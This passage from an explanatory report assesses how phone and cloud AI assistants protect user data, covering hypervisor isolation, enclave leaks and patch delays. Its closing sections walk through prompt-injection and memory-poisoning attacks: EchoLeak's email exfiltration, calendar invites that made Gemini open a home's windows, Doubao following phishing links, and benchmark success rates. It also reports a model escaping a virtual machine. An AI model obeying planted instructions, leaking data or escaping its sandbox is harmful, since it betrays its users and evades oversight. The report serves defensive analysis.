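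Protection for cloud accelerators is more advanced. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that a confidential virtual machine protects the main processor's memory but leaves GPU memory exposed to the cloud operator. Their system, Omega, connects such a machine to an NVIDIA H100 GPU with its own protections. The two verify each other and encrypt the data they exchange. Bodea and colleagues report that Omega performs as well as unprotected deployments. Their threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

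On 9 November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a protected version of its AI accelerators, in Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). The chip protects data and model parameters while processing them. Google says this causes almost no loss of speed, according to *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security* (Williams, 2026). The accelerators still need a trusted host. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google used AMD processors for the host, probably because its audited security software didn't support its own Arm-based processors.

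These advances give device makers another reason to send the assistant's work to the cloud. A company can already rent a protected accelerator in a data centre, while no phone on sale is confirmed to support even realms.

### Recall's data outside the enclave

Even if the model runs inside the protected domain, its results have to leave it for the user to see them. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah examined what happens to screenshots from Microsoft's Recall once they leave the enclave.

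Windows Recall passes decrypted data to an ordinary Windows process that draws its timeline. Hagenah demonstrated that other software running as the same user could obtain screenshots, the text in them and related metadata from that process. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Hagenah described the enclave as "rock solid" and found no weakness in the encryption.

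Some of this material could remain there long after the user stopped using Recall, according to Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*. Hagenah's demonstration could also get the latest screenshot and some metadata, and delete the whole database, without a Windows Hello sign-in.

Hagenah reported the findings to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. On 3 April, Microsoft decided that they were not a vulnerability. It also pointed to the time limit on Windows Hello authorisation, which is meant to restrict malware that tries to exploit a user's sign-in. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* agrees with Microsoft that Recall works as described, and stresses that Recall sends none of this data off the PC.

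Microsoft's position has some merit. Windows generally lets a user's programs interact with one another, and PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* suggests that a full fix might require changes to the foundations of Windows. But Recall makes the consequences of this openness worse. Malware that can only copy the current screen gets an electricity bill only if the user has it open, while malware that can read Recall's output may also get a bill the user closed last month. Hagenah's results therefore show a gap in what the enclave protects rather than a failure of the enclave itself.

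### Google's and Apple's private clouds

If a task needs a larger model than the phone can run, the data has to leave the phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) gives this as the reason for processing even screen contents and end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers. Google's consumer announcement, *Private AI Compute*, promises that no one but the user can access the data, "not even Google".

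If the assistant sent the electricity bill to Private AI Compute, the request would go roughly as follows:

1. The phone proves to a separate server that it may use the service and receives an anonymous token. The token lets it send requests without revealing the user's identity.
2. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
3. The phone checks the attestation of a front-end server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware, and encrypts the bill so that only this server can read it.
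4. The server passes the bill over encrypted connections to other servers that have passed attestation, including those with Google's accelerators.
5. The model returns its answer, and the system discards the bill when the session ends.

The service also protects data in the cloud, although the software that processes the bill can still read it. In 2025, the accelerators ran on a platform that Google called "hardened" and described as having protections "comparable to" those of a trusted execution environment. Staff could not open a command line on these machines, even in an emergency.

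NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the system between April and September 2025. It found that timing differences in the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions, as The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users makes it hard to pick out one person's requests.

Private AI Compute originally kept no data after each task, but in September 2026 Google announced plans to give it persistent memory. The cloud would store each user's context in encrypted form, while the keys would exist only on the user's devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). During a task, a secure enclave in the cloud would briefly decrypt the data, use it, add anything new and encrypt it again.

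An attacker who stole only the stored data couldn't read the electricity account number. But the memory would make a successful attack on the enclave more harmful, because one session could expose years of context instead of one bill. The phone's security would also matter more, because malware that could use the keys on the phone might be able to unlock the cloud copy.

At least some of Gemini's screen automation probably runs outside Private AI Compute or sends data out of it. According to the notice in its beta app, Google may show trained reviewers a screenshot of the electricity app, but data in Private AI Compute is supposed to be accessible only to the user.

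Apple introduced its equivalent, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 and originally ran it only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an extension to Google Cloud for the most demanding work, including agents that use tools. The new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs with Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps the same five requirements:

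- *Stateless computation:* the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards.
- *Enforceable guarantees:* technical mechanisms, and not just company policy, protect the data.
- *No privileged runtime access:* no administrator has a way around the protections.
- *Non-targetability:* an attacker can't single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system.
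- *Verifiable transparency:* outside researchers can check which software the servers run.

Google would own the building and the machines, but Apple devices would send data only to software that Apple had approved. For the most sensitive components, the attestation depends on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor wouldn't be enough to make a fake server pass. Apple planned to phase in the protections over a summer preview, so early requests didn't have all of them.

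Apple also commits to more outside inspection than Google did at first, promising to publish all the software and give researchers access to working servers. In November 2025, Google published only fingerprints of its server programs, and its own systems checked the attestation evidence. By September 2026, according to Pogorelec, Google had added a tamper-proof public record of its server software, which devices will be able to use to check the software before they send personal data.

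### An audit of four system features

Processing the bill on the phone avoids the cloud's risks, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. Chung and Badhe (*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, 2026) audited the public documentation for four features: Apple's on-device Foundation Models, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Android's AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's Recall. They scored each feature's controls from 0 (demonstrably absent) to 3 (enforced and thoroughly tested), or marked them as undetermined.

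| Feature | Limits on data access | Limits on combining and inferring | Retention and deletion | Control of tools and cloud routes | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| AICore and Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

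Chung and Badhe scored the products' documentation and did not test how the products behave. Both work for Google, as did the colleague who checked their method. Chung and Badhe warn against using the scores to rank the products, since products with very different designs can get the same score. Recall and AICore both get a 2 for retention, Recall because Microsoft documents what it stores and for how long, and AICore because Google specifies that it doesn't keep requests. The audit leaves out Google's Private AI Compute.

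The first two columns are the most relevant to an assistant. All four features limit access in broad ways, for example by separating one app's requests from another's, but the documents don't establish limits for each task. Private Cloud Compute, for instance, protects a request only after the phone has assembled it, so its safeguards can't be used to check whether the phone sent one electricity bill or the whole mailbox.

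Chung and Badhe mainly argue that local processing determines where a computation happens, but not whether the data is used appropriately. Suppose an assistant runs entirely on the phone and detects that electricity use falls sharply every August. It combines this with the user's calendar, infers that the house is empty for three weeks and stores the inference. In July, the user asks it to write to a tradesperson, and it mentions the dates in the message. A stranger now knows when the house will be empty, even though the model never sent anything to a server.

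Deleting the original email may not remove its contents from the phone, which may also hold a summary of the bill, an entry in the search index and an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Chung and Badhe treat embeddings as personal data because researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from them. They propose testing deletion by planting a known item, deleting it and then searching every place where a copy of it or anything inferred from it could remain, including logs and caches.

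## How the boundary itself can fail

If Google eventually moved the model and most of the assistant's work into AISeal's vault, the electricity account number would spend much less time in Android's memory, but the user would depend more on the claim that data in the vault stays safe even after an attacker takes over the operating system. Maar's root access on a locked Galaxy S26 Ultra showed that such takeovers happen. The claim has five premises and fails if any of them is false.

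| Premise | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hypervisor is correct | An attacker in Android's kernel gets pKVM to open page 6, which holds the account number |
| Firmware and start-up checks are intact | The phone starts an altered pKVM that protects nothing |
| Devices can't bypass the memory map | A modem or storage controller copies page 6 |
| Shared hardware leaks nothing useful | Other software works out parts of the bill from timing |
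| The attacker lacks physical means | Someone reads the memory chips directly |

### The SESIP certificate

The best-known evidence for the first premise is pKVM's SESIP Level 5 certificate, which Google announced on 12 August 2025 in *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*. SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, has five levels. They range from self-assessment at Level 1 to rigorous evaluation at Levels 4 and 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Android pKVM Earns Highest Level of Security Assurance*.

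The testing company DEKRA evaluated pKVM, and the certification body TrustCB granted the certificate. According to DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025), the company's experts and Google first identified the security requirements and defined the scope. The experts then analysed pKVM at kernel level with tools they had made for the job. Level 5 includes AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis and penetration testing under the international Common Criteria standard. Google says pKVM should withstand a highly skilled, well-funded attacker who may have insider knowledge and access.

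Few people who want to steal an electricity account number come close to that description. But DEKRA's evaluation "comprised software only", so it gives no assurance about a particular phone's chip, or about an attacker with laboratory equipment. The certificate also covers only pKVM, not the other software that a protected guest must trust. TrustZone software can read a protected guest's memory, and Google notes that many trusted execution environments have no formal certification or only a lower one. A phone may therefore combine a certified hypervisor with uncertified software that can also read page 6.

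Google says it will require manufacturers to use isolation technology of the same level for various security operations, but it has not given a date.

### Testing pKVM against a specification

Memarian, Simner and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, with some funding from Google, wrote a precise specification of what pKVM should do with each request (*Ghost in the Android Shell*, 2025). They used it as a *test oracle*, a program that works out the correct result of an operation and compares it with the actual one.

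For example, Android might ask to share page 5, a free page that it owns, with pKVM. The oracle records the state of the page tables before pKVM acts. It then calculates that Android should still own page 5 and that pKVM should now be able to use it too. When pKVM finishes, the oracle compares the real tables with this result. If Android instead asks to share page 6, which belongs to the assistant's guest, pKVM should return an error message and leave the tables unchanged.

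Memarian and colleagues wrote 41 tests by hand and also generated requests at random. Purely random requests would have kept crashing Android, so the generator tracked roughly what owned each part of memory and avoided requests likely to cause a crash. It made about 200,000 requests an hour, and the longest runs lasted 24 hours, or nearly five million requests.

The project found five bugs in pKVM. One let a malicious host overwrite memory with zeros, and another could crash the hypervisor. A third could give unchecked access to hardware devices, but only on machines with very large amounts of memory, so it probably matters little for phones. pKVM's developers acknowledged all five and had fixed four by the time the paper appeared. The researchers found four of the bugs by reading the code closely enough to write its specification, and one by running the tests.

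The work took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 to develop pKVM. That is a modest effort for finding bugs in code that guards every protected guest on a phone. It was practical partly because pKVM is so small.

But tests cover only the requests that somebody tried, so they can't establish that pKVM handles every possible request correctly, as a proof would. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) points out that a program that takes one megabyte of input has far more possible inputs than the observable universe has atoms. Sewell, who also worked on the pKVM specification, and Pichon-Pharabod argue that proving a hypervisor correct down to its binary code requires exact models of the processor, the programming language and the compiler's intermediate code. Researchers have built several of these models but are still working out how to combine them.

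The Cambridge tests also ran in an emulator rather than on a phone. They did not cover side channels or pKVM's handling of devices, interrupts and the IOMMU, the unit that checks devices' access to memory.

### Critical flaws after the certificate

Android security bulletins from December 2025 (Google, 2025) and March 2026 (Android Open Source Project, 2026) listed eight critical flaws in pKVM. Both bulletins came out within seven months of Google's announcement.

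| Component, as the bulletin names it | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| pKVM | 3 critical | 5 critical, 3 high |
| Hypervisor | None listed | 1 critical |
| IOMMU | 1 critical | None listed |
| Start-up code and its signed data | 2 high | 1 high |

Google rates a flaw by the harm it could do if the phone's other protections were turned off or bypassed. A critical rating therefore doesn't mean the flaw is easy to exploit or that anyone has exploited it.

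The published descriptions point to ordinary programming mistakes rather than a faulty design. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-0028* (2026) describes an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its allotted space and wraps round to a wrong value. The overflow was in the code that shares Android's memory with a guest, and could make pKVM write outside the intended area. *CVE-2026-0029* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes another flaw to a logic error in setting up a virtual machine. Because pKVM controls the second-stage page tables, such a mistake could at worst give Android access to page 6.

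To exploit one pKVM flaw listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE, an attacker must already be running code in Android's kernel. pKVM exists to protect guests from exactly this attacker, so the requirement is less reassuring than it would be for most software, where an attacker with that much control could already do nearly anything.

An ordinary app can't normally call pKVM. Memarian and colleagues had to modify the Linux kernel before their test programs could do so. To get the sealed account number, a malicious app would therefore usually need two flaws, one to take over the kernel and another to defeat pKVM, whereas without pKVM it would need only the first.

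There is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-48623* shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of one of the three critical pKVM flaws from December. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who could read a guest's memory might leave few traces.

### Why both can be genuine

DEKRA could have evaluated pKVM properly and still missed these flaws. A thorough evaluation can show that skilled people failed to break the software with the time and methods they had, but somebody with more time or a new tool may later succeed.

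A certificate also applies to particular code, and pKVM keeps changing. Memarian and colleagues report that Android 15 gave pKVM a new memory allocator and new requests for managing it. Neither Google's announcement nor DEKRA's names the version that DEKRA evaluated, so it's unclear from them whether that version contained the later flaws. If the certificate didn't cover device handling, a flaw there would not contradict it.

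The bulletins should still reduce confidence that the current pKVM is free of serious flaws. Eight critical flaws is a lot for such a small program, even one that gets close scrutiny. The certificate is a good reason to prefer pKVM to a hypervisor that has had no independent review, but it is not a good reason to trust a phone that lacks the latest fixes.

### Flaws in start-up code

The second premise concerns the software that runs before pKVM. If an attacker changes the bootloader in the phone's storage, an earlier boot stage should detect the wrong signature and refuse to run it. A genuine bootloader with an exploitable bug is more dangerous, because the attacker takes control after the earlier stage has accepted it.

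The attacker could then load an altered pKVM while recording the fingerprint of the genuine one. The system might still generate the guest's secrets and attestation certificate as usual. The payment company's server would detect no problem and would send its token for the electricity bill to a guest that Android could read. A flaw at this stage can therefore defeat both the isolation and the evidence a server uses to check it.

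Google's December bulletin listed a high-severity flaw in each of Qualcomm's bootloader and MediaTek's preloader, which also runs early in start-up. The Android Open Source Project's March bulletin listed another in VBMeta, the signed data that Android uses to verify its system software at start-up. The bulletins give only the component and the severity, so it isn't clear whether any of the three flaws would let an attacker replace pKVM, or whether the attacker would need physical access to the phone.

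Updates can repair most of this software, but the first instructions a phone runs usually come from read-only memory inside the chip. If those instructions contain a flaw, the manufacturer may be able to work around it in later boot stages, but removing it requires a new chip.

### Devices with their own access to memory

An attacker may start from a device inside the phone, such as the modem, rather than from Android's kernel. The modem has its own processor and handles radio signals from outside the phone. Google's December bulletin listed 28 high-severity flaws in MediaTek and Unisoc modems. If an attacker took over a modem that can read the phone's main memory directly, the IOMMU would have to block the modem's access to page 6.

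The critical IOMMU flaw in the same bulletin shows that this protection can also contain mistakes. It is harder to check than pKVM's page tables. Memarian and colleagues left it out partly because pKVM's device support was newer and the underlying hardware's specification is complex and not entirely clear.

To run at a useful speed, an assistant's model in the vault would need safe access to the phone's NPU, and pKVM would need more code to control it. Moving the model into the vault would therefore add code to the part of the boundary that researchers have tested least.

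### Shared caches and timing

A *side channel* is an unintended leak through timing, shared caches, power use or similar traces. The most relevant one for a model on a phone is the *cache*, a small, fast memory in the processor that holds recently used data. Processor cores often share part of it. Android can't read the guest's data there, but the guest's activity can push Android's own data out of the cache, which makes Android's next access to that data slightly slower.

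Language models may be vulnerable because the memory they read depends on the text. For each token, a model looks up a row in a large table of numbers. The token for "120" always leads to the same row, so an attacker who could see which rows the model used might reconstruct parts of the bill without reading page 6.

The attacker would need to run code on the same chip while the model was working, take very precise timings and know how the model is arranged in memory, which is easy to learn if anyone can download the model. pKVM makes the attack harder because the guest's copy of the model is private. The attacker can't time accesses to a shared copy and has to infer the guest's activity from competition for space in the cache. Many rows compete for the same space, so each observation fits many possible tokens. The leak would be different if the model ran on the NPU, which may not use the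 shared cache in the same way.

An attacker who controls Android can get cruder information with less effort. Android schedules the guest's processor time, so the attacker can measure how long the assistant works. Reading 13 bills takes roughly 13 times as long as reading one. When a guest touches memory that it doesn't yet have, pKVM usually passes the fault to Android to handle, so the attacker can also see when the guest's memory use grows. These measurements don't reveal account numbers, but they might show that the assistant has just read a long document.

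Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation as one of six open problems for protected agents. Kuhne and colleagues leave side channels out of scope for Aster, as do the AnBridge and Omega papers for their systems. The low overheads reported for all three therefore don't account for a defence, such as reserving processor cores for the guest. This premise has the weakest support of the five, although a cache attack on a private guest would probably be among the hardest attacks to carry out.

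### Attacks on the hardware itself

Kuhne and colleagues consider two physical attacks. In a *cold-boot attack*, an attacker restarts the phone or cuts its power, then reads the memory before its contents fade. In *bus snooping*, the attacker records the signals between the processor and the memory chips. Either attack could reveal whatever a running guest has in memory, including the account number and the keys to the encrypted index.

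Both attacks work only if the phone is on, or was on moments before, and the guest's memory is unencrypted. Encryption reduces speed, and Kuhne and colleagues suggest two other reasons why manufacturers might leave it off in the normal world, where protected guests run: it uses more power, and some of the phone's other components may not be able to work with encrypted memory.

Android requires start-up code to wipe protected guests' memory after a restart. This helps against the simpler kind of cold-boot attack, but not if the attacker reads the chips without running that code. If the phone has been off for a while, the attacker has only the encrypted index in storage.

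A third method, *fault injection*, disturbs a chip's power supply or clock to make the chip err. If the error affects a signature check, the phone may accept altered start-up software. Someone with physical access could therefore break the second premise even if the start-up code contained no mistakes.

These attacks take equipment, skill and time for each phone. A thief is unlikely to go to that trouble over a $120 electricity bill, when it would be easier to watch the owner enter the PIN. The risk is greater for people whose phones contain something an organisation would pay to obtain, such as a journalist's correspondence.

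### Waiting for the fix

A fix for pKVM protects only the phones that install it. Because pKVM is part of the kernel image, the phone's manufacturer has to build, test and distribute a system update. Google can't update pKVM through its app store, as it can some other components listed in the March bulletin from the Android Open Source Project.

Google tells manufacturers about flaws at least a month before it publishes a bulletin, but the overall delay can be much longer. According to Lutra Security, Google reserved the identifier for the integer overflow in pKVM on 15 October 2025 and published the flaw on 2 March 2026. This suggests that Google knew about the flaw for over four months before publishing it, although organisations can reserve identifiers before they know of any flaws to assign them to.

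Publishing details of a flaw makes unpatched phones less safe. On 4 March, two days after the bulletin came out, Google added links to the corrected source code, so anyone could compare it with the old code and find the flaw. A phone that received the update in June would have remained vulnerable for about three months after Google described the flaw publicly.

Owners can check their phone's security patch level in its settings. The March 2026 bulletin has two levels, 1 March and 5 March, so that manufacturers can deliver some fixes sooner. All of the pKVM fixes belong to the 5 March level, so a phone that shows 1 March 2026 may have none of them, even though it looks up to date for that month.

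Fixes also tend to arrive in large batches. *Android’s September 2026 Updates Patch 180 Vulnerabilities* (SecurityWeek, 2026) reports that the two bulletins before September's listed no vulnerabilities. *Androidに四半期に一度の大規模セキュリティ更新* (窓の杜, 2026) explains that Android's large updates come in March, June, September and December, and that 32 of the 180 flaws in September were critical. The schedule isn't strict, since *Android’s November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports an even larger batch two months later. Batching gives manufacturers fewer updates to test but delays some fixes.

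Manufacturers have good reason to test fixes. Google withdrew several from its December 2025 bulletin after publication, most because they were incomplete and one because it might have limited users' ability to change their default app for contactless payments. One of the incomplete fixes, for a flaw Google rated critical, did not become mandatory again until March.

Some phones never get the fix. In June, heise's *Patchday* (2026) covered 18 critical Android flaws and addressed its advice to people who still receive security updates. After a manufacturer stops updating a phone, the vault keeps running with every pKVM flaw that researchers publish from then on.

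### AI that finds flaws

AI is making these delays more dangerous. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, reported that an AI model had escaped an ordinary virtual machine. Unlike a pKVM set-up, Dinaburg's used standard KVM and the QEMU virtual machine monitor on a Linux PC with an AMD processor.

Dinaburg's model also attacked in the opposite direction, from a guest into the host, whereas AISeal has to keep the host out of the guest. On a phone with pKVM, a program that escaped through the virtual machine monitor would reach an ordinary Android process, and pKVM would still block it from other guests' memory. The result is therefore not evidence that a model can defeat pKVM, but it makes it harder to assume that flaws in virtualisation software will stay hidden because few people have the skill to find them.

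Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that automated bug-finding helps attackers at least as much as defenders. They see no reason to believe it will catch every flaw, and they expect cheap AI coding to produce larger programs with more mistakes to find. Their argument is strongest for large programs like the Linux kernel. But pKVM is small enough for defenders to search all of it again after every change, and they may eventually run out of serious flaws to find.

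AI may also make proof more practical. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod note that AI is getting better at writing mathematical proofs, and that a small conventional program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI. A proof of pKVM would still cover only what its specification describes. If the specification left out the cache or the IOMMU, the proof would not rule out an attack on the electricity bill through either.

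Even a perfect bug-finder would help defenders only after the manufacturer delivered the fix. If an attacker's model and Google's model found the same pKVM flaw on the same day, the attacker could use it against phones immediately, while many owners would wait months for an update.

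## Why isolation does not stop a deceived assistant

Suppose the phone has every security fix, pKVM has no flaws, and Google has moved the assistant's model and agents into the vault. The user pays bills by bank transfer and has allowed the assistant to use the banking app. A fraudster emails the user a fake electricity bill for the usual $120, with the fraudster's bank account number on it. When the user tells the assistant to pay the electricity bill, it sends the money to the fraudster.

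Nobody broke into the guest's memory or changed its code. The argument that isolation can't prevent losses of this kind has four premises:

1. The assistant has to read messages written by strangers.
2. Its model can't reliably tell information in those messages from instructions.
3. The assistant has the authority to send data or make payments.
4. The boundary around the assistant lets authorised actions through.

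If all four premises are true, a stranger can write an instruction that the model follows and the assistant carries out, even while every memory protection works as designed. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the newest models have made the claim about instructions harder to defend than it was a year ago.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. At the computer company Tymshare, a compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The directory also contained the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills with the debugging output.

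The compiler was a *confused deputy* because it used its own authority on behalf of someone who lacked it. Tymshare's operating system followed its rules correctly when it checked whether the compiler could write to the file. But the compiler was acting partly on its own authority and partly on the user's, and it had no way to specify which applied to each write. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have had no token for the billing file to give to the compiler.

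In the electricity example, the assistant is the deputy. The fraudster can't spend the user's money but can name a payee, and the assistant can pay. The phone's protections all give the correct result:

| Protection | What it checks | Result with the forged bill |
|---|---|---|
| pKVM's page tables | Whether the host may read a page | No forbidden read takes place |
| Start-up checks | Whether the guest's software is genuine | It is |
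| Attestation | Which code the guest loaded | The certificate is valid |
| Sealed storage | Whether the right software is opening the index | It is |
| App permission | Whether the assistant may use the banking app | The user has allowed it |

These protections can stop a compromised kernel. To get the electricity account number from page 6, the kernel has to attempt a read that pKVM's tables forbid, and the processor blocks it. The fraudster never has to attempt a forbidden read, because the assistant legitimately reads page 6 and sends the fraudster whatever it can be persuaded to send.

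The forged bill can deceive the model without containing an instruction to it. "Our bank details have changed" is a statement, and a model that treated the whole email as information could still believe it and pay the wrong account. Accounts departments fall for the same fraud. Perfectly separating information from instructions would therefore stop prompt injection, but the model could still be deceived by ordinary lies.

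The assistant may not catch a forged bill by comparing the account number with earlier bills in its index, because the index also contains messages from strangers. A fraudster could email the new bank details in March and send the forged bill in April. The vault would then hold an earlier email that supports the bill, and encryption would protect that email just as it protects genuine ones. Zou and colleagues call the general problem *memory poisoning* and give the example of planting a false record of the user's preferred bank.

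### Keeping the assistant away from strangers' text

Perhaps the assistant doesn't have to read the email. If the electricity company's app publishes a function that pays the current bill, the assistant can get the amount there, and the money can only go to the company. This is a good solution for bills where such a function exists, but it won't help a user who wants a summary of new mail or a comparison of three builders' quotes.

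The user could also let the assistant read messages only from approved senders, but those messages can contain other people's text. A marketplace's notification may quote a buyer's message, and a bank statement may include a reference typed by the person who made the transfer. An assistant that read no text from strangers would be much less useful.

Security researchers have shown that a single email can be enough to exploit this dependence. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work email and documents for material relevant to each question. The attack worked in four steps:

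1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. Their wording suggested that they were for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put sensitive text from the documents into the web address of an image.
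4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the text to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak as evidence that such threats to agents are already practical. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said no customers were affected. Sealing Copilot's memory would not have stopped the attack, because Copilot was allowed to read the documents and the browser was allowed to load images.

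Attackers can also hide instructions in calendar invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair put instructions in an event's title and waited for the user to ask Gemini, Google's assistant, about the day's appointments. In one demonstration, the instructions told Gemini to wait until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks", and Gemini then opened the windows of a connected home. The delay made the action look like a response to the user. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk, which is not a measure of how often the attacks worked. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem.

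Zou and colleagues tested the phone assistant Doubao by asking it to check a recent email that contained a phishing link labelled "Open in Sheets". Doubao tapped the link without checking its address. When the link failed to open inside the mail app, Doubao copied the address and opened it in a browser without warning the user. Doubao also opened fake versions of WeChat and Gmail when the user asked for the real ones. A fraudster might use the same weakness to send the assistant to a fake electricity app.

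These tests show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Zou and colleagues measured the success rate using MobileSafetyBench, a set of tasks for phone agents. Attacks on Doubao succeeded about 40% of the time according to their abstract, but over 50% according to their introduction. The rate was 4.4% against their own redesigned system, which restricts how untrusted text can influence the assistant.

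### Can models now tell data from instructions?

A language model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. The developer can put markers around the email and train the model to treat the text between them as information rather than instructions. This training makes the model less likely to obey the email but can't guarantee that it won't, because each token the model produces can depend on the whole sequence. A processor can block code in any memory page marked as data from running, but a language model has no comparable mechanism to stop marked text from influencing its output.

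Signatures don't help much either. A valid signature can identify an email's sender, but an instruction in the email is just as dangerous if the sender is dishonest or has lost control of the account.

The best reason to doubt this premise is that recent models resist nearly all attacks in some tests. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's own documentation, reported that attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Companies let people pay bills even though people can't perfectly tell honest requests from dishonest ones either, so a model that failed rarely enough might be acceptable without any firm rule.

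However, a perfect score on 129 scenarios doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. A model that failed 2% of the time would have about a 7% chance of passing 129 independent tests. The measured rate also depends on which attacks are used. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports a 10.0% success rate for attacks on the same model, Opus 5.

PromptArmor took office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and inserted attacks based on techniques its staff had seen in real systems. The attackers' aims included stealing data and installing ransomware. The results for some current and older models were:

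| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to confidently rank models with similar rates, and the list includes GPT-6 Astra but not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. PromptArmor also aimed for attacks that would work on the leading models, so its rates are closer to what a capable attacker would achieve than to what an average hostile email would. Even so, the differences between models are large, and an assistant built on Grok 4.5 would be far easier to deceive than one built on Gemini 4 Carbon.

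OpenAI's own tests gave a result in a similar range. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. The model therefore failed to resist about one in 35 indirect injections, the category that includes forged bills.

These figures may be too favourable for a phone. PromptArmor didn't list Gemini Nano. If smaller models are easier to deceive, moving the work from a cloud model to one that fits in the vault would improve secrecy but make injection more likely to succeed. The gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 4 Carbon is consistent with this, but Flash is also from an older generation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

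OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the latest models already do so well that the tests can hardly distinguish between them. OpenAI responded by training GPT-Red, a model that searches for attacks automatically, and uses the attacks it finds to make other models more robust. Fraudsters could in principle train a similar model.

Models therefore still can't reliably separate information from instructions in late 2026, though that claim now depends on a stricter standard of reliability. A failure rate of a few per cent under skilled attack is much lower than Doubao's 40% or more, although the tests differ, but it is still high for software that can spend money.

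### A thousand hostile messages

Small failure rates matter because sending email costs almost nothing. If each hostile message has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With a success rate of 0.1% per message, the chance that at least one of 1,000 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The expected number of successes is one. The 0.1% rate is illustrative, but it is close to the best published results. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 5, the total success rate over 15 attempts was 2.0%, which would be about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

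A fraudster can also spread the messages across many people. Sending one forged bill to each of 1,000 people gives the same 63% chance that at least one assistant pays. With a million people, the expected number of successes would be 1,000, worth $120,000 in total.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder reported results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, that make this easy to see:

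| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Attacks probably failed almost every time in some situations and succeeded quickly in others. The formula therefore overstates the danger to a single user whom an attacker targets repeatedly.

In a mass mailing, an attacker can benefit from many people using the same model, because wording that deceives one assistant may well deceive others. A fraudster can buy a phone, try 1,000 versions of the forged bill on it, and send out only the one that worked. That version would then deceive the victims' assistants at a rate far above 0.1%. The provider can limit the damage by spotting the campaign and blocking the wording, but some payments may have gone through by then.

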